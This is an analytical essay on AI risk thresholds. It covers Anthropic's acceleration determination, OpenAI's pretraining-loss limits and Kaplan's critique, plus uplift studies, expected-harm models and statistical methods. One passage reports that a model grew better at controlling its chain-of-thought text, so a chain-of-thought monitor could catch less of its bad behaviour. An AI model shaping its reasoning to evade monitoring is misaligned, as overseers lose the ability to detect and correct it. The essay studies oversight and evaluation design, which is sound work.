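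Such a small difference is almost meaningless. If the baseline is 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index, an acceleration factor of 1.97 means progress of 26.8 points a year. The same progress gives a factor of 2.06 with a baseline of 13 points and 1.91 with a baseline of 14. If Anthropic measured progress over six months, a one-point error in the latest model's score could also change the factor by about 0.15. METR may have used other figures, but any estimate of this kind is sensitive to the baseline and the period.

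Anthropic then changed its position in a series of documents for investors. In its original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. An amended version of 2 November added that this had happened before and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* notes that the company had not yet identified any current model as exceeding the threshold. Eight days later, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

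The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, appears to contradict this. It concludes that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns one model, while under the policy the company can also meet the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling across several models. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all its researchers.

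It is reasonable to base a threshold on expectations when the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, Anthropic has already done the research that produced it and may be using the resulting models to develop the next ones. Waiting for a clear doubling in the pace of progress would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and a miss could leave the company without safeguards when it most needed them.

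However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measured result. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. A developer could also forecast slower progress to put off an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic could address both problems by publishing its forecast with a probability and a date, so that others could later check whether it was right.

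It is also unclear how much the determination changes. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development, use AI to look for security threats, and assess its models systematically for dangerous aims. But the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but won't commit to following them alone. Outsiders learn little from knowing that a developer has crossed a threshold unless they also know what it must then do.

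### Shared limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold that doesn't depend on passing or failing any task. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then teach it to solve problems and follow instructions using other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

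Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values, so lower is better. If the developer uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

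In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he connects levels of loss, measured on the company's own computer code, with abilities that appeared at about the same time:

| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: important results on open problems in mathematics |
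| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

The probabilities in the second column assume natural logarithms and are geometric means, so they are typical values, not simple averages.

Pachocki argues for using loss because benchmarks go out of date. The tests used for GPT-2 were too easy for GPT-4, and most modern tests would have been too hard for GPT-2, but the same measure of loss can describe both models. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and commit not to pass each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

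UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in a statement on 30 November. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes to use it with other evaluations. It says the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It also accepts that applying any shared standard will require some judgement.

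Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token are not directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second would seem much closer to a limit of 0.70.

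Developers could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on which text to use, since a model that has seen more code in training will predict code better. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. It also reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of token system after GPT-4. If it doesn't, part of the trend used to set a limit could come from the measurement.

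### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

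The first is that it misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself, and Kaplan put numbers on it. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
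| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points, more than a year's progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

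This is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which always included other measurements. Loss could still serve as an early warning, because developers know it before they finish training a model. It would also have picked up some large changes. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

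Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer could change its training methods to raise the model's loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. An independent evaluator who chose the test text would make some manipulation harder, but would also need to know how the developer had trained the model.

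The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. How serious this is depends on whether the other measurements would also restrict reinforcement learning.

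Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports placing independent auditors inside companies and delaying internal use of a new model before it helps build its successor.

Using several measures would require a rule for combining them. Suppose developers set limits at a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 140. If crossing either limit triggers a stop, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 would all have triggered one. If a model must cross both, none of them would have, because o1 and o3 were still above the loss limit and GPT-4.5 was still below the score limit. The second rule would also do little to prevent manipulation, because a developer could avoid stopping by keeping just one measure within its limit.

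### The cutoff on a continuous scale

Pretraining loss doesn't score each answer as pass or fail, so it keeps the information that such scoring discards. Developers can also measure it very precisely with enough text. But setting a limit on it still turns the result into a pass or fail. If the limit were 0.70, a model with a loss of 0.701 could continue and one with 0.699 could not, even though the second model's typical probability for the right token is only 0.2% higher in relative terms.

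The choice of 0.70 remains uncertain even when loss is measured precisely. Pachocki expects major new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 because earlier improvements brought them, but he doesn't know what they will be. He writes that nobody could have predicted which capabilities would appear at the earlier levels. His reasoning supports caution as loss falls, but it doesn't show that 0.70 is safer than 0.68 by any particular amount.

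Equal reductions in loss may also bring unequal gains in intelligence. The next token can't be predicted perfectly, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. A safety margin of 0.02 might therefore cover a modest gain at a loss of 0.90 but a very large one at 0.70.

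The milestone that would allow developers to pass the limit also needs a cutoff. If the milestone is a better way to monitor models, someone has to test how often the monitor catches bad behaviour and decide what rate is good enough. That standard may have to rise over time. According to IT之家, Kaplan observed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might therefore catch 95% of bad behaviour in one model and much less in the next.

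## From a test threshold to real-world risk

Even a developer that measures its models precisely may not know how much harm would follow if one crossed a limit. Marcus criticized OpenAI's cutoff of 8 out of 10 because nobody knows, he argued, how a threshold in an experiment relates to what would matter in the real world. OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas a real group could take much longer, share the work and learn from its mistakes. He saw "zero reason to get much comfort" from the threshold analysis.

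Marcus is right that the relationship is unknown, but the test could also have overstated the danger. Real attackers may get more attempts than OpenAI's participants did, but they also have to do things the study didn't test.

### Repeated attempts

On one of OpenAI's tasks, 4% of experts passed without GPT-4 and 16% with it. If p is the chance of passing in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

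| Attempts | Chance of at least one pass, internet only | Chance of at least one pass, internet and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 41% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% |
| 30 | 71% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 98% | Over 99% |

A gap of 12 percentage points in the chance of passing on one attempt grows to 49 points over ten attempts. Over 100 attempts it almost disappears, because someone without the model would almost certainly pass at least once. The model would still save time, since a first pass would take about 6 attempts on average with it and 25 without it.

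These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of risk, partly because the 4% represents one expert's written answer. Attempts by the same person are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who lacks a crucial piece of knowledge may fail every time. For example, if a fifth of experts passed 20% of the time and the rest never passed, the average would still be 4% for one attempt, but only 18% of experts would pass at least once in ten attempts. Learning has the opposite effect, because people who understand why they failed have a better chance next time. Real attempts also cost money and may attract police attention.

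### Chains of required stages

An attack is less likely to succeed if it requires several stages. If an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each of five stages, the chance of completing them all is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 40%, the overall chance rises to 1.0%, which is about four times as high but still means that 99% of attackers fail. The same calculation explained low scores on long AI tasks.

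The calculation assumes that every stage is necessary, that people get one try at each, and that passing one stage doesn't make someone more likely to pass the next. Changing these assumptions can affect the result more than adding the model does. If people can try each stage three times, the overall chance of success is 12% without the model and 30% with it. If any failure forces them to start over and they get three tries at the whole project, the chance is 0.7% without the model and 3% with it.

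There may also be more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage is 51%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a stage as a single obstacle underestimates the chance of success.

### Obstacles outside the test

The chance of completing a whole project can't be higher than the chance of completing its hardest stage. Suppose 50% of people can write a workable plan and 1% of those who have one can carry it out. A model that gave everyone a perfect plan would raise the pass rate on a planning test from 50% to 100%, but the overall success rate only from 0.5% to 1%.

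*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that information matters mainly at an early stage of developing a biological weapon, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat". The paper recommends studying the whole chain of events that leads to harm, instead of only what a model knows about biology.

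Peppin and colleagues also reviewed four studies of whether language models help people find information and plan attacks, including one by OpenAI and one by RAND. A third study had no internet-only group for comparison. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to show whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

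That conclusion is stronger than such small studies can support, but the point about laboratory work doesn't depend on them. That point is also consistent with the later trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices finished the core tasks with or without a model's help.

The hardest stage may differ from person to person. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Missing information might be the main obstacle for someone in that group, so a model that gave experts information could be more dangerous than one that gave novices the same information. This is a reason to take the larger gains among OpenAI's experts seriously, although they had a less restricted model than the students did.

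The main obstacle can also change. Anterola and colleagues point to AI systems that help design experiments, guide people through laboratory work, or automate parts of it. None of their examples shows anyone completing a weapon. They conclude that the physical obstacles are still real but provide only temporary reassurance, and that developers should keep checking whether it holds.

### Expected harm

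Instead of asking whether a score crosses a line, analysts can estimate the harm that would follow on average:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. These invented figures show why the probability of success is a poor guide on its own:

| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
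|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | 1,000,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Attack on a large company | 100 | 20% | $5 million | $100 million |
| Catastrophic attack | 0.1 (one every ten years) | 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

If the cutoff were a 10% probability of success, only the attack on a large company would cross it, even though the catastrophic attack has ten times the expected harm. Marcus was referring to the catastrophic kind when he wrote that one malicious expert who created a deadly pathogen would be enough.

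AI can increase any of the three quantities. In a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to carry out an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). A test of how often one attack succeeds would not show that one person could now attack so many targets.

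Expected harm reduces a range of possible outcomes to an average, so a million small frauds and one disaster can have the same average, although most people would consider the disaster worse. Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

### Capability as a proxy for risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

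They call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk". Two equally capable models can pose different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse them, how skilled those people are, and how well prepared society is. A developer that looks only at whether harm is possible may therefore set its capability threshold too low and restrict a model unnecessarily. Capability thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, may also allow very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it.

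Other industries already set risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These numbers are also somewhat arbitrary. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

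Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide whether a developer can release a model. They recommend using them to help set capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which sets out how a capability could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.
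4. Make that level the capability threshold, taking expert judgement and other considerations into account.

For a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, they prefer to limit the additional risk from AI in absolute terms because, in their example, a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in those from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring the increase is also unclear. If every company compared its model with its competitors' models, each could call its own contribution small while the total risk kept rising.

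Developers could also manipulate the estimates, since those that want to release a model have an incentive to estimate a low risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a formal estimate could give the developer's preferred result "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that developers use outside assessors, have different people estimate each stage, and let regulators check the results.

### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

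Using a risk model requires deciding what a test score implies about real-world success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this for one stage of an imagined attack on a large company, creating and using malicious software.

The researchers used Cybench, a collection of computer security puzzles, and chose five that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest one a model could solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model would complete the stage. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without a model, a figure from professional forecasters. Each expert made an estimate, discussed it with a group and then revised it.

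The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of that range came from disagreement between the two groups. On the fourth puzzle, one group's final estimates were 55% to 60%, and both of the other group's were 33%. The more worried group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that neat puzzles were a poor guide to the messier work of a real attack.

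More precise benchmark scores wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the experts were interpreting the same result. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter, and recommend tests that resemble the real task more closely, such as uplift studies.

The estimates are weak evidence. Only seven experts completed all of them, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the question. The participants saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt this pushed their estimates up. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once, an ambiguity that also makes a pass rate hard to interpret.

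Anterola and colleagues report that scores on Cybench have since reached about 93%. At that level, the experts' answers would imply a chance of roughly 40% to 65%, but Cybench scores could rise little further however much models improved.

### Combining the estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this approach to whole attacks. Its risk models often contain dozens of quantities, and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, starting from the risk with little or no AI use.

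The method combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results instead of a single number.

The width of that range depends on whether the errors in the estimates are related. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the chance of completing each is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 40%. If the five errors are independent, high and low values partly cancel out, and 90% of the simulated success rates fall between about 0.1% and 0.5%. If the errors are identical, perhaps because the experts misjudged attackers' skill at every stage, the 90% range is about 0.04% to 0.9%. The ratio of the top of the range to the bottom rises from about 4 to 22.

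*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". Checking the assumption becomes harder as a risk model grows, because five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

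Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to compare developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. They started with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated that harm would increase by about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service.

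About $50 billion of this came from common crimes such as phishing, and $18 billion from more capable attackers. They compared this total with $1 billion, the damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. But the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so exceeding $1 billion doesn't show that the model would cause a catastrophe.

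The calculation also depends on who can use the model. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. The model would get the same capability test score with or without that restriction, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether a release is acceptable.

Anterola and colleagues left out the ways in which AI helps defenders, which they acknowledge could offset much of the harm from common crimes. If defenders prevented all of that harm, the estimate would fall from $68 billion to $18 billion. The main conclusion, that public release would cause more than $1 billion in harm, also holds if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. But these checks do not cover every assumption, and the researchers chose many of the other values themselves, calling them "author-calibrated priors".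 The $68 billion is therefore more an illustration of the method than a forecast.

Their proposed threshold is based on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range, not on the $68 billion. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model, given a fixed amount of computation, completed the range at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

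The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky result does not trigger it. But with the type of interval used, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower limit of at least 5% would prevent this, because a model would then need three completions in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would meet that requirement and GPT-5.5 would not, so whether a model triggers the rule would again depend on the choice of a cutoff.

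### Too little evidence for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to produce a numerical estimate. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to estimate how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to observe any of these quantities, so experts can estimate them but nobody can check the estimates against real outcomes.

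Anterola and colleagues found no test of AI models' biological capabilities that covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has support from independent researchers. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of information, while there are few good tests of the physical stages.

Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

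Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold might look like, but they don't offer one that developers could use now. Such a threshold would require a simulated increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The increase would have to come mainly from the hardest stages, so that better scores on information tests could not trigger it. If the 90th percentile means that a doubling occurs in at least 10% of simulations, the rule would suit someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

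Koessler and colleagues advise against relative measures such as a doubling, and without a baseline nobody can tell how much risk a doubling would add. The proposal therefore shows what researchers need to measure, but it would not limit expected harm directly even with those measurements.

### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose a different kind of risk model for cyberattacks, a Bayesian network. It consists of a diagram with arrows showing which factors influence others, and the probability of each outcome for every combination of the factors that influence it. Analysts can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and update the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

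This changes the calculation for a chain of stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five stages, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 30%, as in the earlier example.

1. If the analyst ignores skill and treats the stages as independent, the overall chance of success is 0.2%.
2. A network with arrows from skill to every stage gives skilled attackers an overall chance of 3.1% and the others almost none. The average is 1.6%, more than six times as high.
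3. If an attacker completes the first stage, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 83%. The chance of completing the next stage then rises from 30% to 43%.

The result is higher because the same people tend to succeed at every stage. An analyst can't detect this from the average pass rate for each task alone.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how analysts could break a broad concern into measurable quantities. They don't propose one definitive threshold. A network could support a rule such as pausing a release if the probability of exceeding a set amount of harm rises above 5%, but someone would still have to choose the 5% and the amount of harm.

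The workshop paper compares Bayesian networks with combining estimates for particular attack scenarios, and finds no agreement on which method suits which kind of risk. The two can overlap, since *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a Bayesian network for its baseline. A standard Bayesian network can't represent a loop, such as when attackers change their methods, defenders respond and attackers adapt again. Large networks also need many estimates. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, analysts need a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

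### Arbitrary parameters

A critic could say that risk models only move the arbitrary choice from the cutoff to the parameters. People would argue about how many criminals will try an attack and how much damage each will do, instead of whether 8 is the right score. A developer might also find it easier to get the answer it wanted, because it could adjust several uncertain estimates. If it reduced three of them by 20% each, the expected harm would fall by almost half, although each change might look reasonable.

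A simple cutoff depends on the same assumptions as a risk model but doesn't state them. A developer that treats a 5% success rate as safe is assuming that few people will try or that each success will do little harm. In a risk model these assumptions are separate numbers, so a criminologist can dispute the estimated number of attempts without judging the biology. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, missing evidence and the stages that matter most.

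This reply works only if the developer publishes the parameters and shows how changing them affects the result. It is also more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues could show that their conclusion about public release held across a tenfold range in the cost of cybercrime. For biological weapons, readers may be unable to check an assumption even when it is published.

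Even for cyberattacks, checking may become harder. The workshop paper warns that as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will have fewer attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline. They may then be able to estimate AI's contribution only through uplift studies.

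## Analyses that use the whole scale

A risk model needs an estimate of how much AI raises people's chances of success. Analysts can often make this estimate more precise by using the full scores they already have instead of only counting passes. The right method depends on whether they want to know about the typical person, the few best performers, or a task nobody has finished yet.

### One average, chosen in advance

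The simplest method is to compare the groups' mean scores. Researchers specify one outcome before the study, such as each person's average accuracy over all the tasks, and afterwards report the difference in means with a confidence interval.

In the invented study, people scored 5 on average without the model and 5.88 with it, with a standard deviation of 2. With 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88-point difference runs from −0.3 to 2.0. Averaging several tasks can narrow the interval, because bad luck on one task partly cancels good luck on another. If the study had five tasks, each with these same figures, and the correlation between scores on any two tasks were 0.3, the standard deviation of a person's average would be about 1.3 and the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.6.

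*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends means over medians for AI evaluations because means reflect extreme scores that medians hide. But means reflect those scores only weakly. If the model raises one person in 25 from a score of 5 to 10 and does nothing for the rest, the mean rises by only 0.2.

A cutoff can work better than full scores when grading is more reliable in one part of the scale than in another. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* shows this with simulated ratings of how well patients respond to lithium, where a cutoff towards one end of the scale had more statistical power than the full scores. The same could happen in an uplift study if graders agreed about excellent answers but graded poor ones inconsistently. Evaluators can check for this by having two people grade the same answers and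 comparing how well they agree at each level of the scale.

### Pass rates at every cutoff

Researchers can also publish the share of people who reach each possible score. The table does this for the two invented groups of ten people who had the same pass rate at a cutoff of 8:

| Cutoff | Internet only | Internet and model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
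| 5 | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| 6 | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| 7 | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The model helped a great deal up to a score of 7 and not at all beyond it. The gaps in pass rate across the cutoffs add up to 170 percentage points, or 1.7, which is the difference between the groups' means. This is always true of whole-number scores, so comparing means is the same as comparing pass rates at every cutoff with equal weight. If only the top scores are dangerous, equal weighting counts the lower cutoffs too heavily.

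The main weakness is imprecision. A 95% confidence band for the whole curve extends about 27 percentage points above and below it with 25 people in a group, and about 14 points with 100. Researchers should still name their main cutoff in advance.

Nguyen and Fithian propose a similar plot for time horizons. It shows each AI's estimated chance of success at every task length, so a reader can find the horizon for a 50% success rate or any other.

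### Ordinal regression

When the steps on a scale are unequal, analysts can use ordinal regression, which relies only on the order of the scores. Its most common form is the proportional odds model. For each score k,

log odds of scoring k or more = aₖ + b × (1 with the model, 0 without).

Here aₖ is the starting level for cutoff k, and e^b is the odds ratio at every cutoff. If that ratio is 2, pass rates of 20%, 10% and 4% at three cutoffs rise to 33%, 18% and 8%.

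Ignoring the size of the steps reduces statistical power only slightly. When scores are normally distributed, the Mann-Whitney U test, which also uses only the order of scores, requires about 5% more people than a comparison of means to detect a small shift. In the invented study, using a cutoff of 8 required almost three times as many.

The method can mislead if the model's effect varies along the scale. In the invented study, where everyone gains equally, the odds ratio rises only from 2.0 at a cutoff of 5 to 2.7 at a cutoff of 9, so a single ratio describes the effect fairly well. For the two groups of ten, the odds ratio is 9.3 at a cutoff of 7 and 1 at a cutoff of 8, so a single ratio would make it look as if the model helped people reach 8 when it didn't. Analysts should compare the fitted pass rates with the actual ones, especially at the top of the scale.

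### Estimating a pass rate without counting

A policymaker may still want to know how many more people would pass. Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues (2012), in *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach*, addressed the same problem in medicine, where doctors find differences in means hard to interpret. The distributional method estimates the pass rate from the mean and the spread:

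1. Calculate each group's mean and standard deviation.
2. Find z, the number of standard deviations from the mean up to the cutoff.
3. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution, and look up the share of it that lies above z.
4. Subtract one group's share from the other's.

In the invented study, a cutoff of 8 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the group without the model and 1.06 above the mean of the group with it. If each group's standard deviation is estimated separately, the standard error of its pass rate (the typical chance error) is φ(z) × √((1 + z²/2)/n), where z is the cutoff's distance from the group's mean in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff, and n is the group's size.

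| | Internet only | Internet and model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 6.7% | 14.5% | 7.8 points |
| Standard error when counting passes | 5.0 points | 7.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Standard error with the distributional method | 3.8 points | 5.7 points | 6.8 points |

A study that counted passes would need about 40 people in each group to match the precision of the distributional method with 25. The formulas in Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, assume the same standard deviation for both groups, which would lower the standard error further, to about 5.2 points. But this assumption is risky in a safety test, because a model that mainly helps a few people widens the spread of scores.

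Sauzet and colleagues applied the method to the birthweights of 1,477 babies. They estimated that the share of babies under 2,500 grams was 2.5 percentage points higher among mothers who smoked, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Counting the babies under that weight would have given a standard error of about 1 point.

The extra precision comes from the assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it disappears if the assumption is wrong. Each row below describes 25 people with a mean of 5.88 and a standard deviation of about 2:

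| Scores with the model | Actual share scoring 8 or more | Distributional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six people score 9, and the rest score 3 to 7 | 24% | 14% |
| Eighteen people score 7, and the rest score 1 to 6 | 0% | 15% |

In the first row, the case that matters most for risk, the model has produced a cluster of very capable people, and the method misses almost half of them. In the second row, the method indicates a danger that doesn't exist.

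A small study can't reliably show which situation applies. Under a normal distribution, between three and four of 25 people would be expected to pass, but six or more would pass by chance about 14% of the time. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since an 8 could mean anything from 7.5 upwards if graders round to whole numbers. Using 7.5 as the cutoff raises the estimated pass rate from 14.5% to 21%.

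Sauzet and colleagues found that small departures from normality have little effect on the results. For lopsided data, they recommend the skew-normal distribution, which has an extra number to describe the skew. The choice of distribution can change whether a difference is significant. When they compared the share of premature births among first-time mothers and other mothers, the normal method (after a mathematical transformation of the data) gave a significant difference of about 2 percentage points, while the skew-normal method gave a difference of 1 point, which was not significant. They trusted the second result because the transformation had not made the data properly normal. However, a skew-normal curve has only one peak, so it would still fit a separate cluster of high scorers badly.

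The method has since become more practical for trials. *A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions* (Sauzet, Breckenkamp and colleagues, 2016) extended it to adjust for other differences between people, which in an uplift study could include laboratory experience. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automated version for detecting harm in drug trials, where researchers routinely label test results normal or abnormal. An AI evaluator could also use the method, but should report the observed pass rate beside the estimate.

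### Hierarchical models

Evaluation results are grouped. A model attempts each task several times, tasks belong to subjects, and each person in an uplift study does several tasks. Treating all the results as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The 200 results then estimate the model's average success rate about as precisely as 36 independent results would.

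A hierarchical model analyses all the layers together. The analyst enters every result, labelled by task, subject and person. In the Bayesian version, the analyst also chooses the starting ranges of plausible values, called priors. The model then estimates a value for each task and for the overall average, with an interval for each.

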